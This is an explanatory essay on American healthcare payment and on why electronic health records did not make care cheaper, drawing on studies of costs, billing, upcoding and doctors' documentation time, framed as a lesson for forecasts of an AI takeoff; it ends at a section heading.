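# Why digital technology has not made healthcare cheaper, and what that implies for an AI takeoff

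## How is American healthcare paid for, and why might a better tool not make it cheaper?

The United States spends a far larger share of its income on healthcare than other rich countries do, and for about twenty years politicians, hospital managers and software firms have expected computers to reduce that spending. They first put their hopes in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's chart and, in the United States, is also used for billing. EHRs did not save as much as promised, but AI has revived the expectation. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Health Care Sector*, cite an estimate by the Harvard economist David Cutler and three consultants that AI could raise the sector's productivity by 5 to 10 percent within five years. Baily and Kane think a gain of that size is possible but expect it to take considerably longer.

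Some forecasters expect an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, in most accounts because AI does a growing share of AI research. Many of them also expect transformative growth, meaning that total output grows many times faster than the 2 to 3 percent a year usual in rich countries. A sceptic can point out that healthcare, nearly a fifth of the American economy, adopted a powerful digital technology and got no cheaper. Whether that should worry the forecasters depends on whether AI makes healthcare more productive, and on whether healthcare's productivity matters for the growth of the whole economy or for the progress of AI itself.

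Answering both questions requires some knowledge of how Americans pay for care, because the payment system is odd enough that a tool can work as intended without lowering anyone's bill.

### The size of the sector, and who pays

Health spending reached $5.3 trillion in 2024, or $15,474 per person and 18.0 percent of GDP, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare (insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people) and oversees Medicaid (insurance for the poor). Its newer projections put health spending at 18.4 percent of GDP for 2025, 18.7 percent for 2026 and 20.6 percent by 2034, according to *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a budget watchdog.

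Healthcare's share of jobs is smaller. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), private healthcare employers had 18.6 million people on their payrolls in October 2026, which works out at 11.7 percent of all nonfarm jobs. Adding social assistance, such as child care and services for families, brings the share to 15.1 percent. Neither figure includes staff of public hospitals, who count as government workers. Healthcare also accounts for much of the hiring. Over the previous twelve months it added an average of 31,000 jobs a month, compared with 48,000 for the entire economy. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that healthcare added another 17,000 jobs in November while total employment fell by 6,000.

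Patients paid only 11 percent of American healthcare spending out of pocket in 2024. Private insurers paid 31 percent, Medicare 21 percent and Medicaid 18 percent, with smaller programmes covering most of the rest. Economists call this third-party payment, because someone other than the patient or the provider pays most of the bill. Even the insurance premium is partly hidden from workers. *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending* (Godwin, Levinson and Neuman, 2026) puts the average premium for an employer's family plan at $26,993 in 2025, of which the worker paid $6,850 directly.

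### From the doctor's note to the payment

When a 70-year-old woman on Medicare sees her family doctor about diabetes and high blood pressure, the doctor examines her, changes a prescription and writes a note in the EHR. Someone in the practice, often the doctor with the software's help, then turns the note into codes. Diagnosis codes record what is wrong with the patient, and another code records what the doctor did. For an office visit, that other code is the visit level, which sets the price. It is a number from 1 to 5 that rises with the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time the doctor spent.

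The doctor's note is the evidence for the level billed. A doctor may think hard about a patient but write only three lines, which may support only a low-paying code. Fuller notes can therefore raise the bill without any change in the care. Coding intensity is health economists' term for how severe or complex the billed codes make patients look, whether or not the codes are accurate. Upcoding is the narrower, illegitimate practice of billing a higher code than the patient's condition or the care supports.

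The practice sends the codes to the insurer as a claim. The insurer's software checks that the patient is covered and that the codes are consistent with each other. For some services it also checks for prior authorization, which is approval the provider must get beforehand. The insurer then pays, refuses, pays for a cheaper code, or asks to see the record, and the practice can appeal. Both sides employ many people to handle these claims.

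Medicare works out the fee from relative value units (RVUs), a point score for each service. One part of the score stands for the doctor's work, another for the expenses of the practice and a third for liability insurance. Medicare adjusts each part for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount, the conversion factor:

fee = (adjusted work RVUs + adjusted practice-expense RVUs + adjusted liability RVUs) × conversion factor

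The conversion factor for most doctors will fall from $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026). Suppose, to simplify the real scores, that a level 3 visit scores 3 units and a level 4 visit scores 4. The level 3 visit then costs $97.89. Medicare usually pays 80 percent of the fee and the patient owes the rest, according to *Physician and other health professional payment system* (2023) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. Medicare would therefore pay $78.31 and the patient $19.58. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, which are generally higher. But they often mirror Medicare's changes, according to Advisory Board's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*.

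The work score reflects the work a service typically requires, so a doctor who finds a way to do it in half the time collects the same fee, unless she bills for that visit based on time spent.

Suppose the same woman later goes into hospital with pneumonia. After she leaves, a specialist coder reads her chart and assigns the codes, and software sorts the admission into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), the category that sets the hospital's fixed payment. Pneumonia with a major complication falls into a higher-paying group than pneumonia without one, so the payment depends a good deal on whether the chart mentions the complication. Except in exceptionally costly cases, Medicare pays the hospital the same for three days as for six. The doctors who treat her bill separately, through RVUs. An insurer may still dispute the result, arguing that the complication was not real or that she did not need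 to be admitted.

### What each kind of payment rewards

Under fee-for-service, providers are paid separately for each visit, test or procedure, so their income rises with volume and billed complexity. Hardly anyone defends the results. In a November 2026 press release for a new Medicare rule, Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said that fee-for-service had "rewarded volume over value". The rule adjusts fee-for-service but keeps it. For example, when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will now pay 20 percent less for the cheaper of the two.

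Capitation reverses the incentive by paying a fixed sum per patient for a period, whatever care the patient gets. Whoever holds the contract keeps what is left over, which ought to make cost-saving tools attractive. But a flat sum would penalize anyone who took on sick patients, so Medicare adjusts its payments to Medicare Advantage plans (private insurers that take over a person's Medicare cover) using risk scores, which reflect how sick members appear in their records. *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that the plans will use AI to raise those scores.

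The accountable care organisation is a middle way. It is a group of doctors and hospitals that shares in the savings if its patients cost Medicare less than a benchmark. CMS reports that 476 of them saved Medicare a net total of about $2.5 billion in 2024, or about 0.2 percent of Medicare's spending that year. The savings are measured against a projection of what the patients would otherwise have cost.

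More broadly, AEI argues that almost nobody in the system gains much from lower total spending. Doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare would lose income if AI eliminated unnecessary care. Employers get a tax break on health insurance that grows with the cost of the plan. Insurers have little reason to fight high prices, because their customers mostly want a wide choice of doctors and an insurer can profit as easily in an expensive system as in a cheap one. AEI infers this from incentives and doesn't measure it, and its view of insurers may be too bleak, since they do refuse claims. Still, these incentives are a reason not to expect savings to reach the payer automatically.

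### Productivity, cost, price and spending

People who argue about whether technology makes healthcare "cheaper" tend to confuse four quantities. Productivity is the amount and quality of care that a unit of labour and capital produces. The provider's cost is what the hospital or practice spends on staff, buildings and equipment to produce that care. The price is what the payer and patient together pay for one service. Spending is the price of each service times the number provided, summed over all services.

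Productivity, cost per admission and total spending can move in different directions. If a hospital buys software that gets pneumonia patients home in four days instead of five, in equally good health, its productivity rises and its cost per admission falls. But the DRG payment stays the same, so Medicare spends as much as before and the hospital keeps the difference. If the hospital then fills the empty bed, national health spending rises even though the sector has become more productive.

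The high level of American health spending and its recent growth may have different causes. Baily and Kane attribute the high level to prices, writing that Americans do not use more care than people in other advanced economies but pay much more for it. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that CMS's actuaries attribute the growth in 2024 mainly to how much care people used and what kind, and less to prices. The American Hospital Association (AHA) quotes an official forecast that health prices would rise by roughly 2.5 percent a year through 2026, at a time when total spending was growing by more than 7 percent. The comparison favors hospitals, but the figures come from the government. They leave more than four points of annual growth for extra care, costlier kinds of care and a growing population. A tool that makes care easier to deliver would tend to add to this part of the growth.

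Productivity is the hardest of the four to observe. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) notes that the output of public health services has no price, so statisticians struggle to measure it. American services do have prices, but they are for visits and admissions, while patients want to get better. The same piece describes the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive as wages rise across the economy, so a rising price does not prove that anyone is gaming the system.

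### Fifteen minutes a day

Suppose a tool such as an AI scribe, which listens to visits and drafts the notes, saves the family doctor 15 minutes a day. She works eight hours a day and sees 20 Medicare patients, all at level 3, with the invented scores from above. This example ignores the cost of the tool. The result depends on how the saved time is used.

| What happens | Price of a level 3 visit | Spending per day | Who gains |
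|---|---|---|---|
| She goes home earlier | $98 | No change | The doctor |
| She sees one more patient | $98 | Up $98 | The extra patient and the practice |
| She documents more fully and bills two visits at level 4 | $98 | Up $65 | The practice |
| Medicare cuts the fee by 3 percent | $95 | Down $59 | Taxpayers and patients |

Only the fee cut makes a visit cheaper. The extra appointment might add less than $98 to national spending, since the patient might otherwise have gone to another doctor, or to an emergency room at several times the price. The doctor might also be right to bill the two visits at level 4, if she had been under-billing because she didn't have time to write everything down.

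In an ordinary market, the extra appointments would eventually lower prices, because some practices with the tool would charge less to fill them and the others would have to follow. In American healthcare, Medicare sets its fees by rule, private insurers negotiate theirs, and a patient who pays a fifth of the bill or less has little reason to shop around. More capacity might weaken doctors' bargaining position with insurers over the years, but otherwise the price falls only when a payer decides to lower it.

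For 2026, Medicare introduced an "efficiency adjustment", which cut the work RVUs of many services by 2.5 percent on the assumption that doctors had become faster at them. It plans to repeat the adjustment periodically, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2026 physician fee schedule*. But *A Halloween “treat”*, a commentary on the rule by the consultancy McDermott+, notes that the cut exempts office visits, which is where this doctor saved her 15 minutes. The law also requires Medicare to offset such changes elsewhere in the fee schedule, so much of the money moves to other services and the total hardly falls.

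Fees can drop for reasons unrelated to any tool. The 2.31 percent cut for 2027 comes mostly from the end of a one-year increase that Congress had passed, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026), and Congress may still restore the money. Baily and Kane are more hopeful about the long run. Once a technology is proven and widely used, they expect insurers to lower their payment rates to reflect the savings, which would press the remaining providers to adopt it. That seems plausible for a technology whose time savings insurers can measure, but it is unclear how many years it would take.

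For a forecast of growth, though, the row of the table to watch is the extra appointment, because only it increases what the economy produces from the same labour. The fee cut moves money from the doctor to the taxpayer without producing more care, and going home earlier raises output per hour but not total output. The extra appointment also raises the health bill, so a rising bill is poor evidence that a technology has failed to make medicine more productive. But the bill would also rise with the two level 4 visits, in which the patients got the same care as before.

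## Did electronic health records lower the cost of care?

The best-known estimate of the potential savings from electronic records came from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, when most American doctors still kept paper charts. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) calculated that widespread use could eventually save more than $81 billion a year, a little under 5 percent of the roughly $1.7 trillion the country then spent annually on health.

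### How RAND arrived at $81 billion

Hillestad and colleagues collected reports, mostly from peer-reviewed journals, of what computers had saved in particular hospitals and practices. They then simulated what would happen if 90 percent of providers adopted electronic records over fifteen years, from 2004 to 2018, and each got at least part of the reported benefit. In the last year of the simulation, greater efficiency saved $77 billion. Nearly half of that, $34.7 billion, came from shorter hospital stays. Another $13.7 billion came from nurses spending less time on administration, and smaller amounts came from savings on drugs, lab tests, scans and typing up dictated notes. Improved safety saved about another $4.5 billion. A doctor who enters prescriptions on a computer can get a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, and each injury avoided saves the cost of treating it.

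They weighed these savings against adoption costs averaging about $7.6 billion a year. They also thought records could help doctors prevent and manage chronic disease, which might double the savings, but the additional savings depended on patients changing their habits.

Hillestad and colleagues admitted that their evidence was thin. They called the savings "potential", meaning what could happen if providers connected their systems and used them effectively, and wrote that they were not making a prediction. They must have raised the estimate, though, by attributing findings that computers had no effect or a bad one to poor or unfinished implementation. They knew that Koppel and colleagues had reported more medication errors after doctors began ordering drugs by computer, but assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid the problem. Cerner, a leading seller of record systems, helped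 pay for the study. However, the estimate left out long-term care and several other possible savings.

They also assumed that providers would reorganize their work. A nurse who spends half an hour less on paperwork saves the hospital nothing unless it employs fewer nurses or she looks after more patients. Hillestad and colleagues expected most of the savings to start only after such changes, and they noted that hospitals might use the freed time to improve care instead. They expected the savings to go to payers in the long run, including about $23 billion a year to Medicare. That looks optimistic for shorter hospital stays, the largest source of savings, because a hospital that receives a fixed DRG payment keeps what it saves.

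### Thirty billion dollars for adoption

In 2008 Hillestad told the Senate Finance Committee that only about 4 percent of physicians had systems with some of the supporting functions he had described. He had identified one reason in 2005. Providers would pay for the systems, while payers stood to collect most of the savings.

Congress responded in 2009 with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. The Act set aside around $30 billion to subsidize purchases of electronic health records, change payment rules and provide technical help, according to *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, a research review by Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021). It emphasized "meaningful use" rather than ownership alone: doctors and nurses should use the system while treating patients, including its decision support (prompts about,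 say, a drug allergy or a needless scan). Fewer than 2 percent of hospitals had met that standard before the Act.

Adoption then rose very fast. Bronsoler and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent of hospitals and fewer than 20 percent of physicians used electronic records before the Act, and that 97 percent of reporting hospitals had certified software by 2014. The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because the 2014 figure counts hospitals that had the technology, whether or not they used it. RAND's figure for 2005 was 20 to 25 percent of hospitals, but it included those that had signed a contract and not yet installed anything. On any of these measures, hospitals reached near-universal adoption several years earlier than in RAND's simulation.

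### RAND's second look

RAND returned to the subject in 2013, when Kellermann and Jones called the technology's performance disappointing in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*. In accompanying slides, they judged the quality and efficiency of care to be "only marginally better (if that)". Annual health spending had meanwhile grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

The extra $800 billion in spending is not a test of the 2005 estimate, because Hillestad and colleagues measured savings against a projection in which spending rose anyway. Even if records had saved the full $81 billion, total spending would still have risen by hundreds of billions.

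Kellermann and Jones blamed the disappointing results on slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange records, and providers who had not reorganized their work, rather than on a miscalculation by the original team. In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), Kellermann described the productivity gains as delayed. Within about a year, slow adoption was no longer a good explanation for hospitals. The other explanations may well be right, as may later ones that put more weight on billing and reporting rules. But they make the 2005 estimate very hard to refute. If the estimate describes what happens when everyone uses the software effectively, its defenders can attribute any disappointing result to ineffective use. Researchers can separately study what records did in the hospitals that actually installed them by comparing hospitals.

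### Hospitals with and without the software

*Hospital computing and the costs and quality of care* (Himmelstein, Wright and Woolhandler, 2010) used a survey of about 4,000 hospitals between 2003 and 2007 to score each hospital on 24 computer applications, then compared the scores with administrative costs, overall costs and quality of care. More computerized hospitals did not have lower administrative or overall costs. Hospitals on a "Most Wired" list did no better than the rest. Heart attack care was slightly better at more computerized hospitals, but the correlation was 0.07, so computerization accounted for about half a percent of the variation between hospitals. Woolhandler argued in a press release from PNHP that most of the software served billing first. She and Himmelstein belong to PNHP, which campaigns for a single public insurer, so their politics may colour that explanation, but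 would not change the correlation.

By contrast, the later *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* used data from 2009 and found that patients in hospitals with advanced records cost 9.66 percent less to treat. The researchers adjusted for observable differences between patients and hospitals, but could not adjust for others, such as better management. A well-run hospital is likely both to buy good software and to control its costs, so the lower costs may not be due to the records. The same problem affects Himmelstein and colleagues' study, where it could have hidden a saving if expensive hospitals bought more computers.

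One way to avoid this problem is to follow the same hospitals over time. Leila Agha's 2014 study, which Bronsoler and colleagues review, did this with Medicare claims from 1998 to 2005. She compared the change at each hospital after it adopted the technology with the change at hospitals in the same state that had not yet adopted it, which removed the effect of lasting differences between hospitals. She also allowed for the possibility that future adopters were already on a different trend. Medicare's spending on a patient in the year after a hospital stay was flat until adoption, then rose for four years to 4 percent above its earlier level. Mortality and readmissions did not change.

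Agha measured what Medicare paid, not what hospitals spent. A rise in payments with no gain in survival could reflect better billing, or extra care that made patients more comfortable without keeping them alive. If a hospital installed electronic records and hired aggressive new managers in the same year, her method would also attribute the effects of both to the software.

*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) studied the hospitals' own costs, using data from thousands of American hospitals between 1996 and 2009. Dranove explained the title in a 2012 post of the same name on The Health Care Blog: supporters claimed that electronic health records could cut health spending by as much as $1 trillion over a decade, yet researchers kept failing to find consistent savings.

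On average, hospitals that adopted electronic records saw their costs rise slightly. In areas where other industries used information technology heavily, hospitals' costs rose at first but fell below their old level after three years. Elsewhere, they were still higher after six years. This is probably because software saves money only alongside people who can adapt it, retrain the staff and change how the work is done, and those people are easier to find where many other employers need them too. Economists call such inputs complements.

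To check whether the software caused the change in costs, Dranove and colleagues used factors that affected adoption but should have had little to do with a hospital's own finances. One was distance from major software vendors, since remote hospitals adopted later. Another was whether hospitals under the same ownership had adopted records in other markets. The estimates were less precise, but they also showed costs jumping and then declining.

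### What the review found on quality and productivity

Bronsoler and colleagues reviewed 975 papers and summarized 65 in detail. They write in the abstract that health IT modestly "lowers healthcare costs", but in the section on costs, and again in the conclusion, they say that adoption tends to go with higher costs, at least in the first years. The body of the paper is more reliable than the abstract on this point because it goes through the studies one by one.

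Their findings on quality are more encouraging. In the most recent medical review they cover, 30 of 37 studies found that the technology helped patients, and none found harm. An earlier review found benefits in about 60 percent of studies and harm in 10 percent. The software may have improved between the two reviews, or hospitals may have learned to use it.

Economists, who worry more about which hospitals choose to adopt electronic records, have found smaller effects. McCullough, Casey and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Health Information Technology on Quality in U.S. Hospitals*, found significant improvements in two quality measures between 2004 and 2007, with larger effects in academic hospitals. Later work by McCullough found fewer deaths among the most severely ill patients with pneumonia and heart failure, a benefit that an average over all patients, such as Agha's, would tend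 to miss. Lin and colleagues, who used Medicare data from 2008 to 2013, found that additional functions in electronic records reduced mortality, but only after some years. The most striking result comes from Miller and Tucker, who studied American births from 1995 to 2006 and estimated that a 10 percent increase in hospitals' use of electronic records cut deaths among newborns by 3 percent.

If that is even roughly right, electronic records made part of medicine more productive but not cheaper, because hospitals lost fewer babies for the same money.

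Direct measurements of productivity are harder to interpret. Lee, McCullough and Town studied 309 Californian hospitals and found very high returns to spending on IT. But they measured output as value added, which is revenue minus the cost of supplies and other bought-in inputs. A hospital that bills more for the same care looks more productive on that measure, so the result can't distinguish better care from higher billing. Hitt and Tambe found that productivity was 1 percent higher in New York nursing homes that adopted records, with a further gain of 1.5 percent or more in homes that involved their staff more in decisions and problem-solving. This finding is similar to Dranove's, except that the complementary skill is inside the organisation instead of in the local labour market.

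The effect on doctors' output varied by specialty. Bhargava and Mishra followed 87 physicians at 12 clinics and measured their output in work RVUs. Once the clinics had finished installing the system, internists produced 1 percent more, paediatricians 2 percent less and family doctors 5 percent less. According to Bhargava and Mishra, this is because internists mostly read information that others have entered, while family doctors and paediatricians have to enter a lot of it themselves.

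### The nurses and the typists

The second-largest saving RAND predicted was in nurses' time, but Bronsoler and colleagues found no sign of it in the number of nurses. Nurses' share of the healthcare workforce rose from 15.5 percent in 1980 to 17.1 percent in 2015. Agha estimated that hospitals employed about 1 percent more nurses after adopting the technology, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Total healthcare employment doubled from about 8 million to 16 million after 1990, with no visible change in the trend around the time of the HITECH Act. Electronic records may still have given nurses more time with patients, but hospitals did not use the time saved to shrink their payrolls, which would have cut their costs.

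The exception is the medical transcriptionist, who types up what doctors dictate. Transcriptionists' share of employment and relative wages both fell, while health information technicians gained in both. Bronsoler and colleagues don't claim that software caused either trend, though it seems the most obvious candidate. Software could do a transcriptionist's entire job but only part of a nurse's. Transcription accounted for $1.7 billion of the $77 billion in savings that RAND projected.

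In nursing homes, the effect on staffing depended on the home's quality. Lu and colleagues found that lower-quality homes increased their nursing staff by 7.6 percent after introducing computerized ordering, while higher-quality homes cut theirs by 5.8 percent.

### The slowdown after 2010

A serious objection to this gloomy account of costs is that most of the studies cover the years before the subsidies. While electronic records were spreading to nearly every hospital, growth in American health spending slowed more than it had in any comparable period since 1960. *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (Cutler and Klarnet, 2026) compares actual spending with a 2010 forecast by government actuaries. Extended to 2024, the forecast implied spending of 21.2 percent of GDP, but the actual figure was 18.0 percent. Spending was $977 billion, or 15 percent, below the extended forecast,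 a gap about twelve times RAND's projected annual saving.

Cutler and Klarnet attribute 68 to 84 percent of the gap to five causes, and the rest is still unexplained.

| Cause | Examples | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower price growth | Private insurers' payments to hospitals and doctors | 24% |
| Cost-saving medical technology | Heart drugs that prevent admissions; joint replacements without a hospital stay | 21% |
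| Lower demand for care | Fewer scans; higher deductibles; prior authorization | 10–26% |
| Better health and fewer births | Fewer admissions for lung disease | 7% |
| Falling cost of older treatments | Drugs losing their patents; cheaper scans | 6% |
| Unexplained | | 16–32% |

Cutler and Klarnet suggest that better storage of images and electronic records reduced the need to repeat a scan when a patient saw a new doctor. This is one of several possible reasons they give for why scanning grew more slowly, along with worries about radiation, higher charges to patients and insurers' restrictions. They do not estimate how much each contributed. Evidence for the mechanism comes from a review of 24 articles, cited by Bronsoler and colleagues, in which Menachemi and colleagues found that exchanging records between providers tends to reduce duplicate scans and procedures.

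But it is unlikely to have been the main reason. Slower growth in scanning accounts for 10 percent of the slowdown in Medicare's spending, and records could explain only part of that. Scanning also began to slow between 2006 and 2008, when fewer than one hospital in ten used electronic records. And Cutler and Klarnet find no similar slowdown in other rich countries, several of which, according to Hillestad and colleagues, had adopted records before the United States did.

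The timing also fits the wider argument poorly. Cutler and Klarnet date the slowdown in total spending growth to between 2005 and 2010, so it probably began before anyone received HITECH money. Skinner (2026), in his *Comments on* their paper, found the case for a lasting slowdown persuasive but singled out cuts in payers' reimbursements as the part that worked. Spending growth picked up again in 2023 and 2024 and stayed high into 2025, when electronic records were already in place everywhere.

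Electronic records could have helped in ways that Cutler and Klarnet did not measure. A hospital that sends patients home on the day of a knee replacement needs to keep track of them, and an accountable care organisation needs data to know whether it is meeting its targets. Records may also have pushed spending up. Cutler and Klarnet cite an estimate that growth in upcoding between 2011 and 2019 added about 3 percent to spending on hospital admissions, but they don't estimate how much of the increase the software made possible.

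The slowdown is evidence, though, that new technology can lower American healthcare spending, at least when it replaces a hospital stay. In Brookings' *Why is spending on health care slowing?*, a podcast about the paper, Cutler said that medicine had become "somewhat more productive" over the past fifteen years or so, giving surgical techniques and drugs as examples.

### No savings, small savings or savings in some places

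Hospitals that adopted electronic records before the subsidies saw their own costs rise slightly on average, and Medicare paid about 4 percent more for their patients. This is the best-supported finding on cost. The 9.66 percent study contradicts it, but its design is one of the weakest for separating the effect of the software from the effect of being a well-run hospital.

Electronic health records lowered operating costs after three years at hospitals in areas with plenty of IT skill, and nothing in the design of Dranove and colleagues' study suggests that this result was due to chance. But the savings went to the hospitals, and neither that study nor any of the others here shows that they reached Medicare, private insurers or patients.

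It is still unknown whether electronic records now produce small savings nationwide. Agha's data end in 2005, Himmelstein's in 2007 and Dranove's in 2009, so all three studied hospitals that had chosen to computerize without the HITECH subsidies, using older software. Hospitals that waited for the subsidies may have done worse because they were less prepared, or better because the software had improved and they could learn from others' mistakes.

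National spending totals can't show whether electronic records lowered costs, but they limit how large the saving could plausibly be. RAND's saving of just under 5 percent would be worth about $250 billion at 2024 levels of spending. The unexplained part of Cutler and Klarnet's gap is between roughly $155 billion and $315 billion, so records would have to account for most of it at the high end of that range and more than all of it at the low end. A saving of 1 percent, or $53 billion a year, would be easily consistent with the totals, but nobody has yet done a study that could detect it.

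## Why did the savings from electronic records not appear?

Hospitals that installed electronic records did not, on average, spend less to produce care, and Medicare, private insurers and patients did not pay less for it. Most popular explanations account for only one of these two failures. For example, higher billing could explain why Medicare paid more, but not why hospitals kept employing as many nurses as before.

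### Fuller charts and higher bills

Hospitals' order-entry systems, in which doctors enter prescriptions and tests, can fill a chart with default text. They also let doctors copy passages from a patient's earlier charts or from another patient's. The resulting chart may make the patient look sicker and so support a higher-paying DRG. *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022) found that hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting such a system, at an estimated cost to Medicare of $1 billion a year.

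The increase was smaller where Medicare used recovery auditors, contractors who search old claims for wrong payments. Medicare tried these audits in six states from 2005 and extended them nationwide in 2010. Auditors who had learned to spot templates and copied text reduced the increase most. Audits don't change how sick patients are, so some of the added complexity was probably exaggerated, although honest hospitals may also have coded more cautiously under scrutiny.

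Other researchers found no such effect. KFF Health News' *Study: Hospitals Using Electronic Medical Records Not Bilking Medicare* reports that Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 393 hospitals that had electronic records with 782 similar hospitals that still used paper, and found little difference in their billing. Adler-Milstein had expected this because she thought hospitals were already billing as much as they could. The comparison might also have been too small to detect a $1 billion effect spread over all Medicare admissions.

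Electronic records could raise bills by helping hospitals exaggerate their claims or by helping them charge for real complications that staff used to leave uncoded. Claims look the same in both cases, so *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (Lin and Joiner, 2025) used the results of 3.5 million recovery audits from 2009 to 2015 to distinguish them. Overpayments did not rise with electronic records, but hospitals with advanced systems had 11.7 percent fewer underpayments. At for-profit hospitals the reduction was 49.6 percent, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*.

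Lin and Joiner conclude that the software made coding more accurate. That may be too generous, because auditors check the bill largely against the chart. If the software has filled the chart with default text about an examination that nobody performed, the chart will support the bill, and an auditor who doesn't recognize default text will find nothing wrong. Medicare pays more whether or not the coding is more accurate.

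All these studies concern hospital admissions. Donald Simborg, who began designing computerized records in the 1960s, told KFF Health News that researchers were looking in the wrong place. He said hospitals had used software to maximize their inpatient billing for years, and the new risk was in emergency rooms and clinics. He had watched doctors use records he had designed and document things they had not done. He didn't think they were crooks, but they were in a hurry and one click filled in the whole form.

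The evidence for clinics and emergency rooms is thinner. According to *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing*, the federal inspector general found that use of the two highest codes for office visits rose by 17 percent between 2001 and 2010, and use of the highest emergency-room code by 21 percent. But most office doctors kept paper charts for most of that decade, so the trend must have other causes too. In *The long-term financial impact of electronic health record implementation*, Howley, Chou and colleagues (2014) followed 30 outpatient practices for two years after they installed electronic records. The practices' income rose, but Howley and colleagues saw no evidence of upcoding. Each practice billed on average for 94 more ancillary procedures a quarter while seeing about 108 fewer patients, according to Healthcare Dive. The practices may have done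 more procedures, or charged for ones they would previously have forgotten to bill.

Higher billing is too small to account for most of the missing savings. The largest estimate, $14.6 billion in extra payments in 2019, comes from *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024), which examined 38 million hospital stays in five states. Between 2011 and 2019, the number of stays coded at the highest severity, relative to population, rose by 41 percent, while the average stay remained at 4.9 days. If hospitals had kept coding as they did in 2011, changes in their patients would have raised the rate of highest-severity stays by only 13 percent. Crespin and colleagues call their estimate of the coding change an upper bound because they could not see everything about the patients' health.

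Even if electronic records had caused all of the $14.6 billion, that is less than a fifth of the $81 billion a year that RAND had projected in savings. They probably didn't cause all of it. One diagnosis code for worsening heart failure appeared on 2.7 percent of heart failure stays in 2016 and on 20.6 percent in 2019, and by then nearly every hospital had used electronic records for years. Hospitals were evidently learning which codes paid, perhaps with the software's help.

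### Meaningful Use and the hours at the screen

To collect the HITECH subsidies, doctors had to use certified software and attest to using it in the prescribed ways. Medicare later cut the pay of doctors who did not, according to RACmonitor's *How Meaningful Use Increases Audits*. The conditions had a clinical purpose, and more than a third of the core requirements dealt with managing medication, according to *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs?* Regulators wanted to avoid subsidizing software with no clinical use, and Remapping Debate's *What about bending the quality curve?* gives systems that simplify billing as a prominent example of what they meant to exclude. The subsidies were therefore not meant for the software most directly designed to cut administrative costs.

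Critics of the programme also blame it for turning doctors into typists. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) measured mouse and keyboard activity for 200,081 doctors who used software from Epic, one of the two largest vendors. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the doctors spent an average of 5.8 hours actively using the record, including 2.3 hours writing notes, 1.1 reading charts, and 0.8 each on orders and messages. About two and a half of the 5.8 hours fell outside clinic hours. Primary care doctors spent 7.3 hours using the record and anaesthesiologists 2.5.

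Observers who followed doctors found similar results. In a study by Sinsky and colleagues, doctors spent 49.2 percent of their time on electronic records and desk work and 27.0 percent face to face with patients, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The same review cites a study in which emergency doctors spent 43 percent of their time entering data and clicked the mouse nearly 4,000 times in a busy ten-hour shift.

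None of these figures measures how much of the time was due to regulation. Doctors also wrote notes when records were on paper, and reading test results and ordering drugs are part of medicine. Payment rules had also shaped the notes long before Meaningful Use. Medicare began tying payment to documentation in 1995, according to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*.

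Medicare provided a partial test in January 2021, when it stopped requiring doctors to document a patient's history and physical examination to justify the billing level of an office visit. It expected the change to save 19 seconds per visit. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) compared the time that 18,392 doctors spent on notes before the change and a year later. Internists saved 16.2 seconds per visit, family doctors 13.8 and orthopaedists 6.6. These figures may overstate the effect, because documentation time was already falling slightly before the change.

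Doctors reported more relief than the logs showed. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 87 primary care doctors at a university hospital system in San Francisco. Eighty-four percent said they spent less time and effort documenting the checklist of symptoms known as the review of systems. But the doctors who reported the largest reductions had not saved more measured time than the others. Some may have used the freed time to write more about the patient's treatment, which would be a real gain that doesn't appear in the total time spent on notes. Still, after Medicare removed a rule that doctors had complained about for years, they spent nearly as long on their notes as before.

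The disappointing results in hospitals also predate the Meaningful Use subsidies, so the program could not have caused them, though it may have made later software worse.

### Who gained from keeping data apart

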